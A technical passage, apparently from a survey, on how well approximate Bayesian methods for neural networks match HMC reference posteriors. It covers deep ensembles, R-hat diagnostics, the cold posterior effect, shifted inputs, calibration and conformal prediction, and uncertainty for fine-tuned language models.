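Stochastic-gradient HMC with cyclical steps came closest to the reference, and mean-field inference was the furthest from it of the methods that average several networks. The deep ensemble was about as close as SGLD, even though only SGLD tries to sample the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues write that the ensemble beat both SGLD and stochastic-gradient HMC on total variation for clean images, but in their own figures both samplers did slightly better than the ensemble. The ensemble beat both on agreement for corrupted images.

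The methods used very different amounts of computation. The ensemble took 25,000 passes over the data, each SGLD chain took 10,000, and the mean-field fit took 800. Izmailov and colleagues also tuned each method for accuracy rather than for closeness to HMC. They didn't score the Laplace approximation or SWAG against HMC, and the study predates IVON, so it doesn't show how close those three methods come.

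The scores also show why accuracy is a poor measure of closeness to the true posterior. On corrupted images, every other method was more accurate than HMC, though the single network was only slightly better, so a method that copied HMC perfectly would have ranked last on accuracy.

The HMC row shows how much the reference chains disagree with each other, which gives a baseline for the other rows. Even perfect samplers would disagree slightly, because each chain has only 240 samples. If those samples were independent, we calculate that the total variation would average about 0.03 on an image that the posterior splits evenly between two classes, and would reach 0.09 only on an image split evenly among all ten. The measured average of 0.074 is therefore more than chance would produce on typical images, so either successive samples in a chain are correlated or the chains are sampling somewhat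 different distributions. The best approximation, at 0.099, is not far above this baseline.

### Why deep ensembles come close

Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Alexander Pritzel and Charles Blundell proposed deep ensembles in 2017. The method trains the same network several times from different random starting weights and averages the predicted probabilities. It does not sample from a prior or add noise.

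An ensemble can match the posterior predictive distribution well because its members often land in different modes and learn different functions. Suppose half of the posterior probability is around networks that give a picture a 0.95 probability of being a cat, and half is around networks that give it 0.15. The exact prediction is then 0.55. An ensemble with members of both types gets close to that even though it ignores the width of each mode. A Gaussian around one of the 0.95 networks can describe its mode's width in detail and still predict about 0.95. Izmailov and colleagues started their mean-field fit from a single trained network, so its 50 draws were probably variations on one function.

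An ensemble can make predictions close to the posterior's without being a sample from the posterior. *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) compares ordinary training with Langevin sampling, which differs from it only by adding noise. With infinitely small steps, the noise makes the weights eventually follow the posterior wherever they started, whereas ordinary training stops at a minimum of the loss. Wild and colleagues prove that if the minima are separate points, a member ends at a given minimum with the probability that its random starting weights lie in that minimum's basin of attraction, the region from which training leads there. The posterior instead weights a mode by its height and width. In a linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, for example, the loss has a single minimum, so every member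 ends there and the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty is zero however little data there is. Wild and colleagues conclude that deep ensembles are not Bayesian in any commonly accepted sense.

In special cases, the ensemble is an exact sample from the posterior. Take the linear model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ with noise-free data and a single observation, $y = 2$ at $(1, 1)$. The posterior is the prior restricted to the line $w_1 + w_2 = 2$. Training with no penalty on large weights changes both weights by the same amount, so a network that starts at $(0.5, -0.3)$ ends at $(1.4, 0.6)$, and the difference between its weights stays at 0.8. If the starting weights are drawn from an independent Gaussian prior with equal variances, the trained weights are exact draws from the posterior. This no longer holds with the usual penalty on large weights, because the loss then has only one minimum and every network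 ends at the same weights.

*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) argues for a looser connection between ensembles and Bayesian inference. In empirical Bayes, one chooses the prior that maximizes the evidence, which is the likelihood averaged over the prior. If any prior is allowed, the best one puts all its probability on the weights that fit the data best. The posterior is then identical to that prior, and an ensemble whose members all reach the best fit is a sample from it. Because this prior is chosen using the data, it no longer describes what was plausible before the data arrived.

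The difference between an ensemble and a true posterior sample is usually hard to see because ensembles are small. Wild and colleagues tested this by training 20 members on a loss with 2,000 equally good minima. Sixteen members each settled alone in a minimum, and adding noise, or a force that pushes members apart, did not change where they ended up. On eight regression data sets, the plain ensemble had the best average log-likelihood on three, the noisy version on three, and the version with noise and repulsion on two. When there are far more modes than members, no method can represent each mode's share of the posterior correctly, and all of them depend on starting points that happen to be well spread.

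Sampling around each mode can still help. In 2024, Sommer and colleagues started HMC chains from the members of a small ensemble, and ten samples per chain were enough to raise the average log predictive density on five of six data sets.

### What R-hat found

All of these scores assume that the three HMC chains represent the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues checked this with $\hat R$, the usual diagnostic. For $M$ long chains, their version is approximately

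$$\hat R \approx 1 + \frac{M+1}{M}\cdot\frac{\text{variance of the chain averages}}{\text{average variance within a chain}} .$$

They computed $\hat R$ for both the class probabilities of the test images (function space) and the weights (weight space). If three chains give a picture average cat probabilities of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, and the probability has a standard deviation of 0.3 within each chain, $\hat R$ is about 1.03. If the averages are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, it is about 1.14.

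About 91% of the CIFAR-10 probabilities and 98% of the IMDB probabilities had an $\hat R$ below 1.1. This suggests that a single chain captures nearly the full variety of predictions on most test examples. Most weights also had an $\hat R$ near 1, but some had very large values, so the chains were sampling different distributions in weight space.

Users on the forum of the statistics package Stan pointed out in *HMC for Bayesian neural networks?* that 1.1 is a loose threshold, since current advice is 1.05 or even 1.01. The difference is smaller than it appears because Stan takes a square root that the formula above leaves out, so with three chains 1.1 corresponds to roughly 1.04 on Stan's scale. A more serious concern is that 9% of the CIFAR-10 probabilities, about 9,000 across the 10,000 test images, failed even the 1.1 threshold.

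The good scores for most weights are also weaker evidence than they seem. Izmailov and colleagues found that most weights had about the same spread under the posterior as under the prior. If the data hardly constrain a weight on its own, every chain will give it the same distribution, even if the chains sample different functions.

Matthew Hoffman, one of the paper's authors, replied in the forum discussion that he had hoped the chains differed only because hidden units had swapped places, in which case their predictions would have agreed fully. The function-space results didn't quite show that, and he was still not sure that anyone had drawn an unbiased sample from the posterior of a finite network. But he was surprised by how close the variation within a chain came to the variation between chains, and he concluded that HMC for neural networks is much less hopeless than he had thought.

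### Do the chains give each region its proper share?

Some critics go further and argue that the chains did not sample the posterior properly at all. The posterior probability of a function is the total probability of all the weight settings that produce it, so functions with large basins should dominate. In 270,000 dimensions, a basin that is 0.1% narrower than another in every direction has a volume smaller by a factor of about $10^{117}$. The critics hold that simple functions that generalise well have the large basins. Chains that jump quickly between basins could agree with one another in function space while spending too much time in the small ones, and the large $\hat R$ values in weight space would be a sign of this. It would also explain why networks sampled with HMC generalise worse than networks trained in the ordinary way, which should be impossible if exact Bayesian updating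 is the best way to learn from data.

HMC mostly predicted better than the alternatives. On clean CIFAR-10 images, its accuracy was 89.6%, compared with 88.5% for the deep ensemble and 83.4% for the single network. It also had the best accuracy and log-likelihood on CIFAR-100 and IMDB. It did worse only on corrupted images. Bayesian averaging is optimal only for data that follow the model's assumptions, so poor results on corrupted images are not evidence that the sampler failed.

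The proposed mechanism also has a problem. HMC's accept-reject test makes the posterior the chain's long-run distribution, so a chain that moved freely between basins would spend the right amount of time in each. More likely, each chain stays in one region. Izmailov and colleagues say that a chain is extremely unlikely to jump between isolated modes, and the large weight-space values fit this explanation.

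But the critics are right that agreement between predictions can't confirm that the chains sampled each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The two stuck chains of Piccioli and colleagues also agreed with each other, and so would three chains in a region with only 10% of the posterior probability.

The chains need not agree in weight space, however, because they may be in different symmetric copies of the same mode. If a weight is near 1 in two chains and near $-1$ in the third, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each, its $\hat R$ is about 180, yet all three chains may give identical predictions. Hoffman described how a sampler could also improve the weight-space values without exploring any new functions, by randomly swapping hidden units between updates. The swaps are valid because the posterior density is the same at every copy. One symmetric copy is enough for exact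 predictions, so the chains only need to give different functions the right probabilities, which neither version of $\hat R$ measures.

In one experiment, Izmailov and colleagues sampled a small regression network whose training data came from a network with weights drawn from the prior. Two chains, both started from weights close to zero, gave almost identical predictions, with high uncertainty away from the data. Izmailov and colleagues could also have started a chain from the weights that generated the data, a stricter test that Piccioli and colleagues later used, but they did not.

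### Diagnostics for single chains

Sommer and colleagues argued in 2024 that both uses of $\hat R$ are unsuitable for neural networks. Averaging it over all the weights can make a network seem to have converged when its first layer hasn't, because weights in the middle layers vary more within each chain, which increases the denominator and lowers the score. In function space, $\hat R$ rises when chains disagree, but in their small networks the chains of a well-calibrated model disagreed substantially, and combining them improved the predictions. Izmailov and colleagues, by contrast, found that two or three chains were only slightly better than one for the same total computation. Hoffman suggested that the posteriors of small networks are harder to move around in, which may explain the difference.

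They proposed checking each chain separately. The chainwise version of $\hat R$ cuts one chain into four consecutive pieces and compares them layer by layer, as if they were separate chains. Their well-calibrated models had values of about 1.1 or lower. They also track the log predictive density on held-out data as each chain's samples accumulate, and stop sampling when it levels off.

Researchers still use the older check. *Active and transfer learning with partially Bayesian neural networks* (2025) applies $\hat R$ to all the weights of networks that predict the properties of materials and chemicals, and reports values between 1.0 and 1.1 for 95% to 99% of the weights. In the HMC study, most weights also had good values, and the few bad ones revealed that the chains differed.

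A chain that has settled in one small region passes both chainwise checks, so they measure only local convergence. More recent samplers don't provide a better reference. Sommer and colleagues acknowledge that their 2025 method, MILE, is biased because it starts from trained networks, runs short chains and leaves out the accept-reject test. In 2026, Sommer and Rügamer still described developing convergence diagnostics suited to neural networks as an open problem.

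## Does a more accurate posterior give better predictions?

The exact posterior gives the best predictions on average if the prior and the likelihood are both right. To make this precise, suppose that chance draws the weights from the prior, then draws the training outputs and one new output from the likelihood with those weights. Given the training data, the new output then follows exactly the posterior predictive distribution. Let $r$ be any other forecast that uses the same data. The expected advantage of the Bayesian forecast in log predictive density is

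$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y_*\mid x_*,D)-\log r(y_*\mid x_*,D)\big]=\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x_*,D)\,\|\,r(\cdot\mid x_*,D)\big)\Big]\ge 0 .$$

This average covers all the problems that the prior could produce, so another forecast may do better on a particular problem. For example, someone who always guesses that a weight is zero will do better whenever the weight is zero.

This result guarantees nothing if the prior or the likelihood is wrong. Suppose a model allows only two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time, and gives them equal prior probability, but the real coin is fair. After 100 flips, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 8, so the posterior odds are about $9^8$, or 43 million to one, in favour of one of the two coins. The exact posterior then predicts heads with a probability of about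 0.9 or 0.1, and its expected log score is $-1.20$ per flip. The prior predicts heads with a probability of 0.5 and gets a better score of $-0.69$.

In this example the posterior becomes too certain too quickly, and statisticians have long studied corrections that slow this down. Experiments on neural networks suggested the opposite correction, which makes the posterior more certain.

### The cold posterior effect

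Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled from posteriors at different temperatures $T$:

$$p_T(w\mid D)\propto\big[p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\big]^{1/T}.$$

The ordinary posterior has $T = 1$. With a Gaussian prior, $T = 0.1$ is the same as counting every training example ten times and dividing the prior variance by ten. As $T$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the highest peak.

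Their main experiment used the image classifier ResNet-20, trained on CIFAR-10. They ran a minibatch sampler with momentum and cyclical step sizes for 1,500 passes over the data and averaged the predictions of 27 sampled networks. At $T = 1$ the averaged predictions were 88.2% accurate, compared with 92.2% for a single network from ordinary training. Accuracy and log predictive density both improved clearly below $T = 0.1$, and even at $T = 10^{-4}$ the sampled networks did better than the single one. For a network that labels film reviews as positive or negative, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

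Wenzel and colleagues then found that many earlier papers had used cold posteriors, in one case because of a coding mistake. Papers on variational inference often multiplied the KL term of the ELBO by a number between $10^{-5}$ and $1/2$, which is equivalent to cooling the likelihood but not the prior. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at $T = 1$.

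### Is inaccurate sampling the cause?

Wenzel and colleagues first suspected that their sampler was causing the cold posterior effect. They tested it on small networks with ten units per layer and data generated from the prior, so that $T = 1$ had to be best on average. Their sampler agreed closely with HMC, and both did best at $T = 1$. On CIFAR-10, changing the batch size from 32 to 256 didn't remove the effect. They estimated that infinitely many samples would lower the negative log-likelihood at $T = 1$ only from 0.358 to 0.341, still worse than at colder temperatures. But these tests don't show that the sampler covered the large network's posterior, because the comparison with HMC used only small networks.

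Izmailov and colleagues got a different result with long HMC runs, which beat ordinary training and deep ensembles at $T = 1$. On the film reviews, they also tried six temperatures from 0.03 to 10, and accuracy and log predictive density were best at $T = 1$. The two studies used different samplers and different prior variances for the reviews (1 for Wenzel and colleagues, 0.02 for the HMC temperature test), and either difference could explain the disagreement.

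Mean-field variational inference can need cooling even when the prior and the likelihood are right, as Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) prove for linear regression in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*. In the earlier example with two weights, where all the data lie at the input $(1, -1)$, the mean-field variance of the prediction is 1.9 times the exact one at that input and 0.1 times the exact one at $(1, 1)$, where there are no data. These ratios average to one, and Odgers and colleagues show that the ratios along the principal directions of the exact posterior always do. They also prove that, if every weight has the same prior variance, the average variance of the predictions at the training inputs is at least as high under the mean-field fit as under the exact posterior.

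Setting the temperature to $T$ multiplies every variance in the fit by $T$. In the example, the fit is exact at $(1, -1)$ when $T = 0.53$, but at $(1, 1)$ it would be exact only when $T = 10$. A cold posterior therefore helps on inputs like the training data, and a warm one helps on unfamiliar inputs.

The error can be much larger in high dimensions. Suppose 10,000 weights each have a prior variance of 1, and we make 100 observations, with noise of variance 1, at an input whose entries are all 0.01. The exact variance of the prediction at that input falls from 1 to about 0.01. The mean-field variance falls only to 0.99, because the data barely reduce the variance of each individual weight.

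Experiments on image classifiers agree with this theory. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared seven approximate methods on three image data sets, at temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$. The two mean-field methods, Bayes by Backprop and IVON, had a pronounced cold posterior effect and the weakest scores even at their best temperatures. The Laplace approximation gave mixed results. Ensembles whose members repel one another in weight space were fairly stable across temperatures, and both kinds of ensemble they tried often matched or beat ordinary training. Every method used the same priors and likelihoods, so the differences must come from how the methods approximate the posterior or from their tuning, which was limited and aimed at accuracy.

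### Are the priors wrong?

The usual Gaussian prior on weights implies an odd prior over functions. When Wenzel and colleagues drew ResNet-20 networks from a prior with variance 1, a typical network put most of its probability on the same few classes for every CIFAR-10 image, which a good classifier would not do. But changing the prior variance did not remove the cold posterior effect, and the effect was stronger in deeper or wider networks.

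With HMC, Izmailov and colleagues found the choice of prior much less important. Every prior variance they tried gave better predictions than ordinary training, although very small variances helped less. On film reviews, the log predictive density was $-0.311$ with a Gaussian prior, $-0.317$ with a mixture of two Gaussians, and $-0.304$ with a logistic prior, which allows more large weights. They suggest that wide priors do little harm because an average of overconfident networks can still be well calibrated.

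Cheng and colleagues also found little difference between four families of prior, including two that allow very large weights. They contrast this with 2022 experiments by Vincent Fortuin and colleagues, in which priors that allow large weights improved predictions and weakened the cold posterior effect under minibatch sampling. The choice of prior may matter more when the inference method can represent the prior's effects. Cheng and colleagues kept the scale of each prior fixed, so their result concerns only the prior's shape.

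A better prior does not necessarily remove the effect. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that priors chosen using the data seem to weaken the effect in small models and strengthen it in larger ones.

### Is the likelihood wrong?

Laurence Aitchison argued in 2021 that the problem is the likelihood, because people curate image data sets. Suppose three people label each picture independently, and the data set keeps only the pictures on which they agree. If a network gives a picture a 0.8 probability of being a cat, the probability that all three say "cat" is $0.8^3$, or 0.51. The right likelihood for that label is therefore the usual one cubed, which is equivalent to a likelihood temperature of $1/3$.

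Curation accounts for some cooling but probably not all of it. A temperature of 0.1 would require ten people to agree on every picture, and *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* reports that curation explains only part of the cold posterior effect.

Data augmentation may be another reason why a temperature below one improves predictions. At each training step, the network usually sees a randomly flipped or shifted copy of each picture. In effect, this averages the log-likelihood over the copies, so a picture counts once however many copies the network sees. If the copies provide extra information, the picture should count for more, and a temperature below one gives it more weight. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022), by Gregor Bachmann and colleagues, shows in theory and experiments that cooling the likelihood is enough to correct the error from augmentation.

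Izmailov and colleagues tested this directly by turning off augmentation in the code of Wenzel and colleagues, and the cold posterior effect disappeared. Wenzel and colleagues had run a similar test, but they had also replaced batch normalisation. In that test, accuracy was 87.1% at $T = 1$ and 87.8% at $T = 0.019$, and the log predictive densities were nearly equal. With augmentation, cooling had raised accuracy by about four points or more.

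However, using the wrong likelihood for augmented data does not fully explain the cold posterior effect. Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, constructed proper likelihoods for augmented data, and the effect persisted. Turning augmentation off also lowers accuracy. HMC reached 89.6% on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, compared with 92.2% for ordinary training with it, although the two experiments used somewhat different networks and numbers of images.

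Sanyam Kapoor and colleagues proposed in 2022 that the usual likelihood overstates the noise in the labels. In regression, the noise variance specifies how noisy the outputs are. The standard likelihood for classifiers has no such setting, and the labels of CIFAR-10 have almost no noise. If one network gives a correct label probability 0.9 and another gives it 0.99, the second network's ordinary likelihood is only 1.1 times the first's per picture, but at $T = 0.1$ the ratio is 2.6. Kapoor and colleagues found that, at $T = 1$, a likelihood with an explicit noise level could match or exceed the results of cooling.

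These explanations are compatible. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021), by Lorenzo Noci and colleagues, reproduced the cold posterior effect with each of the three factors alone. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues from theory and experiments that the effect, whatever its cause, occurs only if the posterior at $T = 1$ underfits. Observing the effect therefore shows that something in the model or the approximation prevents a good fit, but it doesn't identify the cause.

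The effect also appears outside image classification. *Priors Matter* (2025) tested Bayesian agents that learn to play simplified video games, and colder posteriors gave higher scores. Curated labels can't be the cause there, because the agents learn from their own experience. *Priors Matter* also cites a proof that, under certain conditions, tempering does not affect predictions when there is a lot of data. For example, in a linear model with 100 weights, 50,000 examples and a wide prior, uncertainty about the weights adds variance of about $0.002\,T$ times the noise variance at a typical training input, so changing $T$ from 1 to 0.1 makes little difference. With as many weights as examples, the added variance is $T$ times the noise variance. Neural networks often have more weights than examples, so temperature can still matter for them.

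### Why exact averaging can fail on shifted inputs

HMC did best on clean images but worst on corrupted ones. For example, it was 44% accurate on heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, compared with 69% for a single trained network. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) attributes such failures to weights that the training data do not constrain.

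MNIST is the clearest case. Its corner pixels are black, with value zero, in every training image. A first-layer weight on such a pixel always multiplies zero, so it has no effect on the likelihood. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for that weight is exactly its prior. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights drives the same weight to zero.

Suppose a unit has 100 weights on black pixels, each with a prior variance of 0.1, and fog raises all those pixels to 0.5. Their contribution to the unit's input then varies across the posterior with a variance of $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.5^2 = 2.5$. Averaging over many sampled networks would cancel this noise in a linear model's mean prediction, but it doesn't here because the unit is nonlinear. If the rest of the input is $-1$, a ReLU unit would output 0 without the noise, but its average output over the posterior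 is 0.25.

Pixels that are always zero are one case of a more general problem. If $\sum_j c_j x_j = c_0$ for every training input, the corresponding combination of weights and bias keeps its prior distribution. For example, if two neighbouring pixels are always equal, the data constrain the sum of their weights but not the difference. Random noise makes the pixels differ, so the difference between the weights affects the output. Rotating or rescaling an image is more likely to leave such relations intact, and HMC did fairly well on those changes. Convolutional layers have the same problem with relations within the small patches they process.

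Izmailov and colleagues confirmed the mechanism on MNIST by adding noise only along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. The single trained network lost little accuracy, while the HMC average became much less accurate. Deep ensembles avoid the problem because the penalty used in training removes the untested weights from each member. Without the penalty, those weights would stay at their random starting values. Mean-field inference may benefit here from underestimating the variance in directions the data leave free, as it does at $(1, 1)$ in the two-weight example.

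Exact inference fails here because the prior describes the problem poorly. It treats corner pixels as being as important as central ones, and the training data can't correct that. In the linear regressions of Odgers and colleagues, the prior is right, so the wide spread of predictions on unfamiliar inputs is appropriate.

Izmailov and colleagues therefore proposed a different prior for the first layer, a Gaussian with covariance $\alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs and $\epsilon$ is small. Under this prior, weights have little freedom in directions where the inputs don't vary. It improved accuracy on most shifted data sets and made HMC competitive with deep ensembles, though a single trained network was still better on images with altered contrast. Priors that allow more large weights didn't solve the problem. Cooling to $T = 0.01$ helped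 with noise but made results worse for brighter images, with little gain on average.

### Samplers against strong baselines in 2026

Newer samplers have nevertheless outperformed strong competitors on clean images. The table gives the log predictive densities that Sommer and Rügamer report for three image classifiers.

| Network and data | Weights | Baseline | Baseline score | Sampling score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
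| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | Deep ensemble | $-0.30$ | $-0.26$ |
| Vision transformer, Imagenette | 22 million | Deep ensemble | $-0.99$ | $-0.77$ |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | Averaged weights | $-0.56$ | $-0.31$ |

Sampling improved the predicted probabilities more than the accuracy. It raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 90% to 91% and left the transformer's at 77%, but the geometric mean of the probabilities the transformer gave to the correct class rose from 37% to 46%. The 73-million-weight network also had a lower calibration error, 0.005 against 0.014. But its baseline was a single network whose weights are an average of snapshots from training. Part of the gain may therefore come from averaging the predictions of many networks, which an ensemble would also do. In their survey from the same year, Gillis and Trappenberg still rate deep ensembles as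 the gold standard for uncertainty estimates.

These scores don't show that the samplers represent the posterior more accurately. A higher expected score implies predictions closer to the exact ones only if the prior and the likelihood are right, as in the formula at the start of this section. When they are wrong, moving away from the posterior can raise the score, as cooling did for Wenzel and colleagues. The samplers in the table also depart from the exact posterior. The sampler for the largest network adds a penalty that keeps the weights close to a trained network, which narrows the distribution much as cooling does. The sampler for the other two networks starts its chains at trained networks and undoes unlikely steps. Either change could improve predictions while making the sample less accurate.

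One way to test an approximation's accuracy separately is to generate labels from networks drawn from the prior, as Wenzel and colleagues did with their small networks. The formula then applies, so the method with the better average score over many such data sets gives predictions closer to the exact posterior's.

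## When are approximate uncertainty estimates good enough to use?

Most people who want an uncertainty estimate need to know how often a model will be wrong, whether the current input resembles its training data, which experiment to run next, or whether an action is safe. They don't need the posterior itself, and an approximation can be good enough for one of these purposes and useless for another.

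### Calibrated probabilities on familiar data

When new inputs come from the same source as the training data, two methods that need little compute can correct a network's uncertainty estimates without a posterior over its weights.

Temperature scaling divides a classifier's class scores by a single number $T$ before turning them into probabilities. People choose the $T$ that gives the best log predictive density on held-out data. Suppose a two-class network gives a probability of 0.95 to every picture it labels "cat", but only 81% of those pictures show cats. Setting $T = 2$ turns the 0.95 into 0.81. The order of the classes stays the same, so the accuracy doesn't change. But one number can't correct errors that differ between inputs. If half of those pictures are sharp and half are blurred, and the label is correct for 95% of the sharp ones but only 67% of the blurred ones, every picture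 still gets 0.81.

Conformal prediction comes with a guarantee. Instead of a probability, it gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen frequency, say 90%:

1. Hold out $n$ labelled examples and give each a score for how badly the network did, such as one minus the probability it gave to the correct class.
2. Sort the scores and take the one at rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the threshold, where $\alpha$ is the error rate one accepts.
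3. For a new input, output every class whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. The new example's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it falls at or below the threshold at least 90% of the time. This argument does not depend on the network. Haußmann and colleagues contrast this guarantee with ensembles and approximate Bayesian networks, which rely more on empirical checks.

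The argument requires the examples to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*, see this as an advantage of Bayesian methods, which can model data that depend on one another across space and time. The guarantee also holds only on average across inputs. For example, 90% sets could contain the right answer for all of the easiest 80% of inputs but only half of the rest. The sets are also large if the network predicts poorly.

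Many scientific users choose between ensembles and variational inference. Chemists train neural networks to predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms, because the quantum-mechanical calculation is slow. *Bayesian Neural Networks versus Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification* (Farris, Artrith and colleagues, 2025) compared an ensemble of five such networks with two variational methods, mean-field Gaussian and radial. The radial method draws one random radius for all the weights, so the weights depend on one another. The table gives averages over five runs on structures of titanium dioxide and on small organic molecules. Errors are in thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, and a lower negative log-likelihood is better.

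| Training data | Method | Mean error | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanium dioxide, 6,330 structures | Mean-field | 21 | $-2.9$ | 0.13 |
| | Radial | 21 | $-2.2$ | 0.06 |
| | Ensemble | 6 | $-4.2$ | 0.10 |
| Titanium dioxide, 1,265 structures | Mean-field | 54 | $-0.5$ | 0.27 |
| | Radial | 77 | 58 | 0.05 |
| | Ensemble | 35 | $-3.3$ | 0.20 |
| Organic molecules | Mean-field | 7.7 | $-1.7$ | 0.15 |
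| | Radial | 7.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| | Ensemble | 7.1 | $-4.3$ | 0.14 |

The ensemble had the best log-likelihood every time. The radial method on the small data set had the lowest calibration error in the table but by far the worst log-likelihood, because a few of its predictions were very wrong and had very small stated uncertainties. An error ten times the stated standard deviation adds about 50 to that example's negative log-likelihood, but a few such outliers barely affect a calibration curve. Someone who checked only calibration would have chosen the radial method, the most dangerous of the three.

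These results are weaker evidence against Bayesian inference than against variational inference. The networks had 2,642 weights for titanium dioxide and 38,105 for the molecules, which is small enough for MCMC, but Farris and colleagues did not try a sampler. Sommer and Rügamer used one on a small regression task about airfoil noise. One chain of 1,000 samples matched the log predictive density of an ensemble of 35 networks, which took longer to train even on ten processor cores. They see this as evidence that sampling now beats both rigid approximations and larger ensembles for the same computing time. Their case is persuasive for small networks. On image classifiers, samplers clearly beat ensembles in log predictive density but only slightly in accuracy.

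For data similar to the training data, an ensemble or a temperature-scaled network is usually good enough, but conformal prediction is better if the application requires a guaranteed error rate. Sampling is worth the extra effort when small improvements in the predicted probabilities matter.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Neither temperature scaling nor conformal prediction helps to recognise inputs unlike the training data. With two classes, dividing the scores by $T$ never changes which of two inputs gets the higher confidence, so temperature scaling separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs no better than before. Conformal prediction loses its guarantee because the new inputs are no longer exchangeable with the held-out ones. Haußmann and colleagues warn that most uncertainty methods are calibrated only for data from the same source as the training data, and that whether their uncertainty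 rises on other data depends on the method.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs doesn't require a posterior over the weights either. Several of the methods that Gillis and Trappenberg rate among the best need only one pass through one network. One measures how far an input's features, the values in a late layer, are from the centre of each class. Another fits a probability density to the features of the training data and flags inputs where the density is low. These methods fail when the network maps an unfamiliar input to the same features as a familiar one, because both inputs then get the same score.

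Ensembles instead detect such inputs by how much their members' predictions differ, since networks that agree on the training data can extrapolate differently elsewhere. Approximations around a single network allow less variation between predictions, which is consistent with the small gains from the Laplace approximation in the tests by Daxberger and colleagues.

### Language models

Papamarkou and colleagues argue that the largest models need Bayesian methods most. In January 2024 they gave two chatbots the formula for sulphuric acid in a standard text notation and asked whether the molecule was called "osmium tetroxide". Bing Chat answered yes with 100% confidence, and Llama 2, an open model from Meta, answered yes with 90%. The newest models are much more capable, but the argument doesn't depend on that example. People often fine-tune large models on small data sets and then use them on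 material unlike their training data, and uncertainty about the weights should matter in both cases. Papamarkou and colleagues also expect that a model able to detect gaps in its knowledge can identify when to defer to a human expert.

One gap in the argument is that a posterior over the weights gives uncertainty about the next word, while the chatbots stated their confidence in the text they wrote. Averaging over weights may improve the word probabilities without making the stated confidence more accurate.

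A posterior over all of a large model's weights is out of reach for most people, so researchers restrict it to a small part. The most common choice is a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which turns a fixed pretrained weight matrix $W$ into

$$W + s\,BA,$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow, $A$ is short and wide, and $s$ is a fixed scale. For a $4096 \times 4096$ matrix and rank 8, the adapter has 65,536 weights instead of 16.8 million.

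Laplace and variational methods both work on adapters. In question-answering tests by Cong and colleagues, both gave much lower calibration errors than ordinary fine-tuning. Each question in these tests has a fixed list of possible answers, so calibration is easy to define and check.

An adapter's posterior can also help a model keep what it has learned. Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, fine-tuned Llama 2 on one book after another, using an adapter of about 200,000 weights. After each book they fitted a diagonal Laplace approximation and used it as the prior for the next. This prior penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier books and leaves the other weights free to change. The model kept a low loss on the earlier books, while a model trained in the ordinary way forgot them. The crude posterior was good enough because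 the task only required a rough idea of which weights to protect.

Duffield and colleagues tested sampling on a newer model, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. They sampled all 218 million weights of the last attention layer while fine-tuning on science textbooks. They did not use an adapter, although Sommer and Rügamer cite the work as an example of adapter sampling. They ran ten stochastic-gradient HMC chains in parallel from different random seeds and took one sample from each. The test used 100 scientific statements in English with the last word missing, and the same statements in Samoan, which did not appear in the textbooks. AUROC is the chance that a random Samoan statement gets a higher uncertainty than a random English one, so guessing scores 0.5.

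| Model | Uncertainty measure | AUROC | Loss on English |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Total | 0.62 | 4.68 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Total | 0.80 | 4.20 |
| One chain | Total | 0.85 | 4.28 |
| One chain | Epistemic | 0.17 | 4.28 |
| Ten chains | Total | 0.90 | 4.40 |
| Ten chains | Epistemic | 0.95 | 4.40 |

Most of the gain from 0.80 to 0.95 came from averaging ten models. The rest came from separating out the epistemic part of the uncertainty, which measures how much the models disagree. The loss on English rose from 4.20 to 4.40, so the typical probability of the correct word fell by about 18%. This increase may be partly chance, since the loss varied by 0.14 between repeated runs of ordinary fine-tuning.

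The single chain failed badly. Its epistemic uncertainty was higher for English than for Samoan about five times out of six. Duffield and colleagues suspect that the chain stayed in one mode, so its samples were nearly identical and made similar predictions even on text they couldn't handle. Such a posterior estimate is worse than none, because a user would take the agreement between samples as a sign that the model knows the answer.

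It is unclear how much of the ten chains' result is due to sampling. Duffield and colleagues point out that their method differs from an ordinary deep ensemble only by a noise term, which becomes very small for large data sets, but they didn't test an ensemble of ten ordinary fine-tuned models. The task is also easy, since any language-identification program could separate English from Samoan. A harder test would use English questions about subjects the model has only partly learned.

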